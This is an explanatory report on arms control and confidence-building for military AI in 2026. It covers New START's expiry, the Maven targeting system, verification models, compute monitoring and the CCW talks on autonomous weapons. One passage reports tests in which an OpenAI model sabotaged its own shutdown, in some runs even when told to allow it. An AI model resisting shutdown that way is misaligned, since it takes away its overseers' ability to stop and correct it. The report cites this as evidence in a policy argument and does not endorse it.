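# Arms control and confidence-building for military AI when great powers are in conflict

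## Arms control, confidence-building and military AI: the background

Arms control means agreed limits on developing, holding, deploying or using a weapon, whether or not those limits are legally binding. States have placed such limits on poison gas, blinding lasers, landmines and nuclear missiles. For more than a decade they have discussed weapons that pick and attack targets without human help. Since 2023 they have also discussed military AI more broadly, meaning any AI that armed forces use, from logistics to targeting. The United States, Russia and China are the states whose consent would matter most, and relations among them are bad. The last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it.

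### Limits on forces and signals of intent

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, is an example of a limit on forces. Each country could have at most 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including spares. The negotiators capped spares because a country with hundreds of empty launchers could break out of the treaty by loading them, according to *New START at a Glance*, a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for such treaties.

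A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a notification, a hotline or a rule of conduct, that makes intentions clearer without limiting forces. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline so that either leader could ask the other what an alarming event meant before reacting to it. The hotline did not require either country to remove any missiles from service.

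Both kinds of restraint come in weaker and stronger forms. The weakest are talks, in which governments promise only to keep meeting. In a political commitment, a government publicly promises to do something, or to refrain from it, without taking on a legal obligation. The strongest form is a legally binding instrument, a treaty or protocol that creates obligations in international law for the states that join. Ceilings on launchers have usually come in treaties, while confidence-building measures more often rest on political commitments. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts even tacit restraint as arms control.

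Legal form is also a poor guide to how well a limit holds. Russia suspended its implementation of New START in February 2023, though the treaty remained in force for another three years. Liang reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026) that six days after the treaty expired, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia was still keeping within the old ceilings and would do so for as long as the United States did, although the ceilings were no longer legally binding.

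### What military AI covers

CNAS considers a ban on all military uses of AI probably infeasible because the technology has so many civilian uses, though limits on particular military uses may be possible. Most governments seem to agree. In views they sent to the UN secretary-general for a 2025 report, states welcomed AI for logistics, training, cyber defence and intelligence, and many saw the greatest risks where it supports decisions to use force, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026).

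An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Someone still decides to launch it, but nobody approves the particular vehicle or person it hits. There is little public evidence of such use. The best-known report comes from Ukraine, where the drone maker Saker told *New Scientist* in October 2023 that its Scout quadcopter had attacked Russian targets on a small scale without a human operator. Saker was describing its own product, and an outsider who examines a burnt-out vehicle cannot easily tell whether a pilot or software chose it as a target.

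A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action to a human, who decides. Here the record is much fuller, above all for the Maven Smart System, which the United States used in its war with Iran in 2026. Maven grew out of a project that the Pentagon began in 2017, when its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. The software company Palantir builds the present version. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, sets out the steps:

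1. Data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals flow into a single map. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed it from 179 sources.
2. Computer-vision models search the imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
3. A user selects a target, and the software ranks the forces that could strike it. The user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

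Language models also let users query the data in plain English. Anthropic's Claude has been used for this, but in 2026 the company refused to drop contract terms that ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed agreements with other AI companies.

Maven makes targeting faster and reduces the staff it needs. CSIS reports that in US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the work of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. NATO bought its own version of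 Maven in 2025, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

A thousand targets in a day works out at one every 86 seconds. That average does not show how long anyone looked at each target, because much of the work comes earlier. According to Defense One (2026), intelligence staff first build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places not to strike. A specialist matches targets with munitions, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners then turn the database into a war plan and orders for units. Maven shortens some of these stages, but Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target.

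Critics doubt how much that requirement achieves at such a pace. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become a formality through automation bias, the tendency of people to accept what a machine suggests. Critics most often cite the US cruise missile strike of 28 February 2026 on a girls' elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 170 people, most of them children. US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. Klare, describing a preliminary military assessment, writes that the site had also gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told *The New York Times*, however, that the cause was probably human error and not new technology. The strike is therefore weak evidence about AI in particular, but it shows that human reviewers can miss a mistake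 in the underlying data.

Rules are difficult to draft because only a human decision separates a decision-support system from an autonomous weapon system, and that decision may take an hour or consist of a single click. Diplomats use the term "human control" for the requirement that people make, or can stop, decisions on the use of force, but states disagree on what this requirement entails.

Nuclear command systems warn of an attack, advise leaders and transmit launch orders. The available estimates suggest that AI still has a small role in them. The News, a Pakistani outlet, reports that AI is believed to be confined to support work such as maintenance and monitoring, with no part in launch or targeting decisions. Nuclear forces are secret, so this is a guess by outsiders. In his 2025 report, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans,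 not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use. The United States and China have had their own understanding on this since 2024.

### Relations between the powers in 2026

In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's central limits for one more year. President Donald Trump at first called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump said he wanted a new and "modernized" treaty instead. His officials wanted it to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones that New START left out, and to deal with China's growing arsenal. The day after New START expired, China's disarmament ambassador said his country would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage".

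Press reports in February described US and Russian officials discussing an informal six-month truce on weapon numbers. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, said "I know of no such agreement" when asked about a temporary deal. If the two sides are restraining themselves, they are doing so without a written agreement or inspections.

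China bases its refusal on how much smaller its nuclear arsenal is than those of Russia and the United States. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that China has about 620 of the world's 12,187 warheads, while Russia and the United States together own about 83 per cent of all usable ones. China is building warheads faster than any other country, and Washington focuses on that growth. But even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States has today, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

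On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, China. In their joint text, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no negotiations, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The three countries, with Britain and France, have held regular nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results on arms control, as Daryl Kimball points out in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Kimball advocates disarmament and judges the summit harshly, but Reuters' account also indicates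 that no arms control negotiations are under way.

Trump, Xi and Putin's peace declaration does not mention the conflicts involving their countries. Croucher lists them in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026): Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine is nearing its fifth anniversary, the United States and Iran are blockading each other around the Strait of Hormuz, and Chinese jets are practising for an invasion of Taiwan.

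AI is missing from the text too, although Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for it were good. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that analysts expected the disputes over AI, trade and the wars to outlast the summit. The AI rivalry is both commercial and military. Washington began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In March 2026 the US deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, gave Maven a permanent place in the Pentagon's budget, arguing that the US needed to keep an advantage in the speed and quality of decisions. A government that expects such an advantage from AI has a reason to avoid limits on it.

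### Voting rules and channels

The outcome of arms control talks depends heavily on their procedure. Under a consensus rule, any participating state can block a decision. The 191 members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review it by consensus every five years. In May 2026 they negotiated for four weeks, and the conference president wrote four drafts. He removed much that had caused objections, including a reference to keeping human control over nuclear weapons, and expanded the text on confidence-building measures such as crisis communications and contacts between armed forces. A dispute over a paragraph on Iran still prevented agreement, and he never put the text forward for adoption. It was the third such conference in a row to fail, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

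The main talks on autonomous weapons follow the same rule. They take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts has led the talks since 2017.

The UN General Assembly votes by majority. On 1 December 2025 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons with 164 states in favour, 6 against and 7 abstaining, as Bruun and colleagues record. The United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained. The resolution would have failed under a consensus rule, which gives every great power a veto but ensures that any agreement has the consent of all of them. A majority can adopt a resolution without the great powers, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations and do not bind the states that oppose them. Some governments avoid both procedures by forming a like-minded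 coalition, a group of states that agrees on rules among itself without waiting for those that object. Such coalitions produced the treaties banning anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008).

Talks also differ in who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, who can commit their governments but must defend official positions. The US-Chinese meeting on nuclear weapons in Washington in November 2023 was a Track 1 meeting, and the two governments did not continue the talks. Track 2 talks bring together unofficial experts, such as academics and retired officers. Because they are unofficial, they can try out ideas that no ministry has approved, but nobody has to act on their conclusions. Track 1.5 talks include both officials and unofficial experts.

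### Four questions for any agreement

Four questions make it possible to compare arrangements as different as a treaty and a round of expert talks.

- **Who took part?** CNAS quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who argues that a ban can hardly count as successful if most states ratify it but the makers and users of the weapon stay out. New START had both of the states it needed in 2010. By 2026 Washington thought that it needed China as well.
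- **What was agreed?** A number, such as 800 launchers, leaves little to interpret. A promise to keep "human control" leaves a great deal.
- **Could it be checked?** Verification is the means by which one state checks that another keeps an agreement. New START allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base the inspectors could choose one missile and count the warheads on it, under covers that hid their design but not their number. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk. A drone's autonomous mode may be no more than a setting in its software, which offers an inspector nothing similar to count.
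- **Did conduct change?** CNAS treats arms control as successful only where it restrains what states build, deploy or use. Both parties to New START announced that they had met its limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018. This is the hardest question to answer, since a state may keep a promise only because it never wanted the weapon, and armed forces rarely publish what they would otherwise have done.

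## What rivals need before they can agree

Almost every state has renounced chemical weapons, but nine still have nuclear weapons, which could kill far more people. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, an article adapted from the CNAS study, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) attribute such differences to whether states want a limit and whether they could make one work.

States want a limit when the harm they fear from a weapon outweighs its military value. They may fear its effect on civilians, the temptation it creates to strike first, or its cruelty, as with lasers that permanently blind people. Nuclear weapons do the most harm, but the states that have them value them too much to give them up. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control works best for weapons that are not especially valuable.

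For a limit to work, states also need a clear line between what they may and may not do, enough control over their own forces to keep them from crossing it, and some way to check on each other. It helps if only a few states have to agree.

### Three uses of AI measured against the conditions

Armed forces place a high value on autonomous weapons. President Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy promises that the United States will dominate in them, and in January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a plan to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a commentary from the Canadian think tank CIGI. A weapon is also easier to ban before armies rely on it, as happened with blinding lasers in 1995. That opportunity may be passing for autonomous weapons. Blanchard's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous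 weapons* says that the war in Ukraine has brought them into use on the battlefield, although the public record of their use is still thin.

Militaries would find decision-support systems even harder to give up, given the time and staff that Maven saves. Because a person approves each target, the software provokes less of the revulsion that helped to ban gas and blinding lasers.

Giving a computer the authority to launch nuclear weapons is the opposite case. Nobody has seriously proposed it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025). The harm is easy to imagine. Many experts and governments fear that AI in nuclear operations will make miscalculation more likely, as the Arms Control Association notes in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025)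 sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement on a launch. A state that promises this gives up nothing it wanted, so the promise is easy to make but restrains little.

Rivals need a clear line, and Lamberth and Scharre find that total bans have held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Drafters have also guessed wrong about what to forbid. Before the First World War, the European powers banned poison gas only when projectiles delivered it, so Germany was technically within the rules when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915.

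The line between autonomous and human-controlled weapons is clear in principle, but the same drone may be able to work with or without an operator's approval. It is not obvious where to draw such a line for decision-support systems, because a single click can count as approval.

Launch authority has the clearest line of the three, but the disagreement over what "human control" means extends to nuclear weapons, according to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025). If software alone processed the satellite and radar data, concluded that an attack was under way and gave the president a confident recommendation, the president would still decide, as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* points out, but would have no other information. In November 1979 someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a US warning computer and set off a false alarm. An AI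 that worked only from the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic tape imitates that data.

Governments must also be able to keep their own promises. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held back from bombing cities. In August 1940, German crews strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. Autonomous weapons could produce similar accidents. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, warn that a government may be unable to explain why its AI failed or to promise that the failure will not recur, which gives a rival little reason to believe it was an accident. With decision support, compliance depends on every officer who approves a target taking the time to look at it, whereas launch authority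 rests with a handful of people at the top.

Moscow and Washington could settle the main Cold War limits between themselves, and an agreement on nuclear launch would need nine governments. An agreement on autonomous weapons and targeting software would need many more, because civilian firms develop most of the underlying technology and any army can adapt it.

A promise about nuclear launch therefore meets most of the conditions, while a limit on decision support meets almost none. All three are hard to verify.

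### Why inspections are hard to accept

Rivals that arm against each other often spend heavily and end up roughly where they started. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual reason given for why rivals don't agree to stop, is not a complete explanation, because a state can prove its honesty by allowing inspections. The problem is that inspectors also see more than they need to verify compliance.

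Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 and could have shown this by opening every site. But the sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that guarded him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams, and the US government was backing attempts to overthrow him. Saddam obstructed the inspectors to protect himself, US officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

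Coe and Vaynman put the argument into a model in which one state may secretly try to arm and another watches it. Without inspections, a deal holds only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ in each period. A cheat that succeeds gets W, instead of the V it gets when its rival punishes it. The left side is the expected penalty. A cheat can lose up to S, the deal's whole benefit. It loses this if the attempt succeeds, since everyone then learns of the new weapon, or if the attempt fails but the rival detects it, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ, which is below 1, discounts the next period's payoffs.

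Inspections raise τ, but they also give the inspecting state information that would help it in a war or an arms race. If it learns enough, it will prefer using that information to keeping the deal. A deal therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. For some weapons, no level of inspection meets both requirements.

A cruder version shows how this can happen. It has two conditions:

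1. The chance of detection times the penalty must be at least as large as the gain from cheating.
2. The security loss from inspection must be smaller than the value of the deal.

In an example with invented numbers, a deal is worth 50 points to the inspected state, cheating gains it 20, and being caught loses it all 50. To cancel the expected gain from cheating, inspectors need at least a 40 per cent chance of catching it, since 0.4 × 50 = 20.

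| Weapon and inspection (invented numbers) | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Security loss | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers: satellites and short-notice visits | 70% | 35 | 5 | Yes |
| Targeting software: a look at the drones from outside | 5% | 2.5 | 2 | No, cheating pays |
| Targeting software: a yearly reading of the code | 20% | 10 | 25 | No, cheating pays |
| Targeting software: permanent monitoring of all code | 80% | 40 | 70 | No, inspection costs more than the deal is worth |

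Launchers pass because they are large and counting them reveals little. A light inspection of software finds almost nothing, while a thorough one reveals too much, because a rival that can read the code may learn what the weapon looks for and how to hide from it. Keeping the gain from cheating at 20 in every row also understates the difficulty with software. Building missiles takes years, but an army could send new code to a fleet of drones in a day, and in Coe and Vaynman's model faster arming requires closer monitoring.

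The last row would pass if someone found a way to monitor the code that cost less than 50. Negotiators solved a similar problem for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of US and Soviet land-based missiles. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", until its officials realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. It later proposed a sensor at a single factory, which would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of other missiles. Fujimoto and Benz describe another device from the same treaty. It measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from the outside.

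States can sometimes do without inspectors. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships and relied on spies and newspapers to check compliance, because nobody could hide a battleship during the years it took to build. They reached no agreement on aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed how small its stocks of war material were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

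Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, tested a related argument on 24 military technologies. They asked how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and industry rely on the technology. By the 1970s a nuclear missile in its silo looked quite different from a space rocket on its pad, and an inspector who saw one learned little about the rest of the army. With drones and cyber weapons, military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones and the technology is widely used, so Vaynman and Volpe place them in a "dead zone" with motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and satellites. The only arms control agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification and which states have "notoriously violated", in the words of *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end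 up in the dead zone too, but this is an extrapolation, because their data cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them and exclude technologies that only improve a weapon's performance.

States sign some agreements that nobody can check. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent have no oversight. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

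Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time of shared danger. Coe and Vaynman hold that good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary. The INF Treaty fits either view. The factory sensor solved a technical problem, but it arrived only after Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power and relations had begun to improve. According to *Enemies in Agreement*, New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, Vaynman has since argued that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can itself make a deal possible.

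### What a check on military AI could detect

A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can have the same airframe, camera and radio. They differ in their code, which satellites cannot see and the owner can change after inspectors leave. Even reading the code may not show how a system will behave, because an advanced AI system stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers, and people generally cannot work out from them why it produces a given result. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* concludes that any agreement to limit military AI would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory and support arms control for AI, concede that no current method can show whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

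Lamberth and Scharre are less absolute. They suggest fitting weapons with devices that would alert inspectors to any software change, or storing the permitted program in hardware that nobody can rewrite. Such devices would detect an update to a declared drone, but not an undeclared second fleet. They might also make a routine improvement just before a conflict look like a violation.

States could also limit something visible instead of software. Those worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, including piloted ones. Inspectors could recognise a forbidden drone by its size and weapons. Similarly, several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile because nobody could easily see which ones carried nuclear warheads. But a drone ban would require armies to give up their piloted drones too, and the war in Ukraine has made that much harder to accept.

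Much of the recent technical work concerns the big computing centres where companies train and run the most capable models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six layers of checks on AI development and deployment at this scale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a cheating state spends billions of dollars on AI and perhaps billions more on evading detection.

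*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes the nearest equivalent to the INF factory sensor, a device that manufacturers would add to AI chips. It would check that a computation followed the agreed rules without showing the computation to the rival. If it worked, it would reduce the security loss from monitoring, but it would need an enclosure that could withstand tampering by a determined state. A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), suggests that the same device could make US oversight of chip exports more private and multilateral.

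Such methods might catch an undeclared training run on thousands of chips, but they would not catch a drone switching modes, because running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. Decision support falls in between. A language model inside a system like Maven is trained in a large computing centre, but monitoring there might show only how much computing power the training used, not that an army later used the model to rank targets.

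Fujimoto and Benz propose a ceiling on computing power for military AI alone, with tamper-resistant monitoring. Their proposal rests on the untested hypothesis that computing power tracks danger more closely in military systems than in AI generally. The ceiling would not cover a model that a company trained for civilian customers and an army later adopted. It would also become outdated quickly. Lamberth and Scharre cite research showing that the computing power needed for a given level of image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a developer could match a three-year-old result with a sixteenth of the computing power.

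### The case against AI arms control

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject international controls on advanced AI in general, not only on weapons. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies.

Their starting point is that the United States and China want different world orders, that AI is a means of shaping that order, and that no treaty can remove this political conflict. But Washington and Moscow also had a conflict that no treaty could remove when they signed their arms control treaties. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. Fujimoto and Benz give the classic reply, which goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, that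 enemies can still share an interest in avoiding outcomes that are bad for both.

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China would cheat while the United States complied, because American law enforces treaties at home and the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that nobody obeyed them in China. They cite Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union as precedents. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) adds that the United States typically keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

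Versailles is a mixed precedent. Coe and Vaynman cite British and French officials who believed that Allied inspections in Germany worked while they lasted, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that the victors knew of the violations but lacked the will to punish them. In the small model above, that means the penalty is zero, so no rate of detection can deter cheating. On one-sided compliance, Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, though democracies were somewhat more likely to keep complying. Morrow studied the laws of war, not peacetime treaties, so his findings are only a partial answer to the charge against Washington.

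Another objection to a treaty is that China is behind in advanced models and chips, and would gain if a treaty slowed everyone else down. That would be a reason for Washington to bargain hard, but it would not rule out a deal. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that governments have long used arms control to seek advantage as well as stability and disarmament. The Nixon administration combined these aims when it negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. This history does not show, however, that good terms on AI are available.

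The strongest premise is the technical one, that arms control works by counting things and AI is a general capability. In Dodge and Hochberg's example, the same model can write a legal brief and then draft a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find no change in the inventory. But Lamberth and Scharre point out that states have regulated particular uses of equally general technologies, for example by banning poison gas but not chemistry as a whole.

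Dodge and Hochberg also claim that nobody can inspect or cap computing time, talent or electricity. This is hard to reconcile with their proposal that the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people, because Washington would have to know where the chips go. They admit that enforcement has gaps. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. Tracking chips well enough to enforce these restrictions would also make it easier to verify an agreement on large-scale computing.

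They also worry that cooperation would spread the technology. Under Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, some of the material and training meant for civilian use ended up helping weapons programmes. Intrusive inspections of AI could have a similar effect, and the proposal for the chip device cites this danger as a reason for adopting it. But a promise to keep AI away from launch decisions, unlike Atoms for Peace, does not involve sharing technology.

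Dodge and Hochberg put the "half-life" of the West's control over key inputs at five to ten years, so denial would delay the problem without settling it. Denial also would not prevent accidents. They report tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow the shutdown, and they write that AI-based arms are developing "a mind of their own". If so, a Chinese weapon that its owners could not control would endanger Americans too, and both governments would have an interest in preventing it. Dodge and Hochberg's case is persuasive against a treaty on targeting software, because nobody could check compliance, but it is much weaker against a promise that Washington would want to keep whatever Beijing did, such as human control over nuclear launch.

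### Why confidence-building measures need less checking

If two navies promise to telephone each other whenever an uncrewed ship malfunctions, neither has to open a factory or hand over code, so each gives up almost no security. Breaking the promise also gains little. To use invented numbers, if the arrangement is worth 5 points to a navy and a breach gains it 1, the other side needs to notice only one breach in five to remove the incentive to cheat.

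Rules of conduct have a similar advantage. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should try to manage behaviour where they cannot verify capabilities. A rule about how an uncrewed ship acts near other vessels applies whatever program the ship runs, and the crews of those vessels can see whether it complies. Lamberth and Scharre consider this an especially promising area for agreement, and Horowitz and Scharre have drawn up a longer list of measures. But other states learn of a violation only after it has happened, and a software update can change a ship's behaviour overnight. Rules of conduct also cannot govern software that works out of sight, such as a targeting program in a headquarters or an AI in a nuclear command post.

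Lamberth and Scharre hope that easy agreements will lead to harder ones, as the landmine ban probably helped to produce the ban on cluster munitions. The UN secretary-general's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters is exploring a similar idea. Its interim report (UNIDIR, 2026) surveys confidence-building measures as a way to reduce near-term risks while laying foundations for arms control. The board will make its full recommendations in June 2027. The Cold War suggests that harder agreements can take a long time to follow. After setting up their hotline in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union went on building long-range missiles for nine years before agreeing to the first limits.

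## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

In May 2014, diplomats from the states that belong to the CCW met in Geneva for four days to discuss weapons that choose their own targets. In November 2026, at the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, those states agreed to spend two more years writing an "instrument" on such weapons, but left open whether it would be binding. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the CCW, and each can veto any sentence of a text, so the talks show what the three will accept together and how the veto affects what gets written.

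### Eleven principles and no limits

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its rules on specific weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, are in five protocols, and each state chooses which to join. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons wanted a sixth protocol. The Fifth Review Conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts after informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite its name, the group is open to every party and consists largely of diplomats.

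In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. They agreed that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. They also agreed that states should review new weapons for legality, guard against hacking and theft by terrorists, and avoid holding back civilian technology. None of the principles rules out any weapon. The parties said only that human control, which they called "human-machine interaction", could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. An army could claim to meet that standard either by testing its software carefully before a war or by having officers approve every shot.

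Many states wanted to go further at the Sixth Review Conference in 2021, but the United States and Russia, among others, did not. The parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let states work on the content without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty or a set of guidelines.

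### The rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, answered that mandate with a "rolling text". He circulated a draft, delegations argued over it, and he issued a new version to try to meet their objections. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (2025) by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), opens with the caveat that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A paragraph could therefore be dropped in the last week, even after two years of meetings.

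Delegations debated the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" at length in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). States that want a person to be able to stop an attack insist on "control". "Judgment" suits the United States, because the Pentagon's policy refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require anyone to approve each target. "Context-appropriate" lets the amount of either vary, so a ship's crew under missile attack could leave more to the machine than troops in a city could.

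Support for turning the text into a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. A year later there were 76, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, or 55 per cent of its members, which would have been enough to open negotiations under a majority rule.

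The opponents took an active part in the group's March 2026 session. Russia spoke more often than any other country, and the United States was also among the five most active. The parties' annual meeting in November 2025, where formal decisions are made, was planned for three days but lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Delegations skipped the general debate and set the dates of the next sessions.

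### What the experts agreed in September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but the definition a mixed success.

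His main objection is to "operating together". Earlier drafts used "functionally integrated", which limited the definition to components that a weapon needs in order to work. A military weather station, for example, may help a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. The new wording is looser. Suppose a surveillance drone films a vehicle, a program in a headquarters classifies it as a rocket launcher, and a battery elsewhere fires. Together they may form an autonomous weapon system for a few minutes, and the next target may involve a different drone and battery. A state could not always say in advance which of its equipment the definition covers. It might also have to subject software that only processes data to the legal review that the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons.

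In den Bosch, the chair, told the delegations that the new phrase meant the same as the old one but avoided terms they understood differently. A post on EJIL: Talk! questions whether the two phrases mean the same thing. Negotiators often reach consensus this way, by replacing a disputed term with a vaguer one and leaving the dispute for later.

The 2024 and 2025 versions of the rolling text would prohibit states from using an autonomous weapon that causes unnecessary suffering, that nobody can direct at a specific military target, or whose effects its users cannot limit as the laws of war require. States could use other autonomous weapons within limits on the kinds of target and on the area, duration and scale of an operation. They would also test the weapons, train the people who use them and, where appropriate, give operators a way to switch them off.

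The prohibitions mostly repeat existing law, which already forbids all indiscriminate weapons. The restrictions add more, because they specify what an army must do to keep a legal weapon within the law. But the CCW has no inspectors, and the text left each state to test and review its own weapons.

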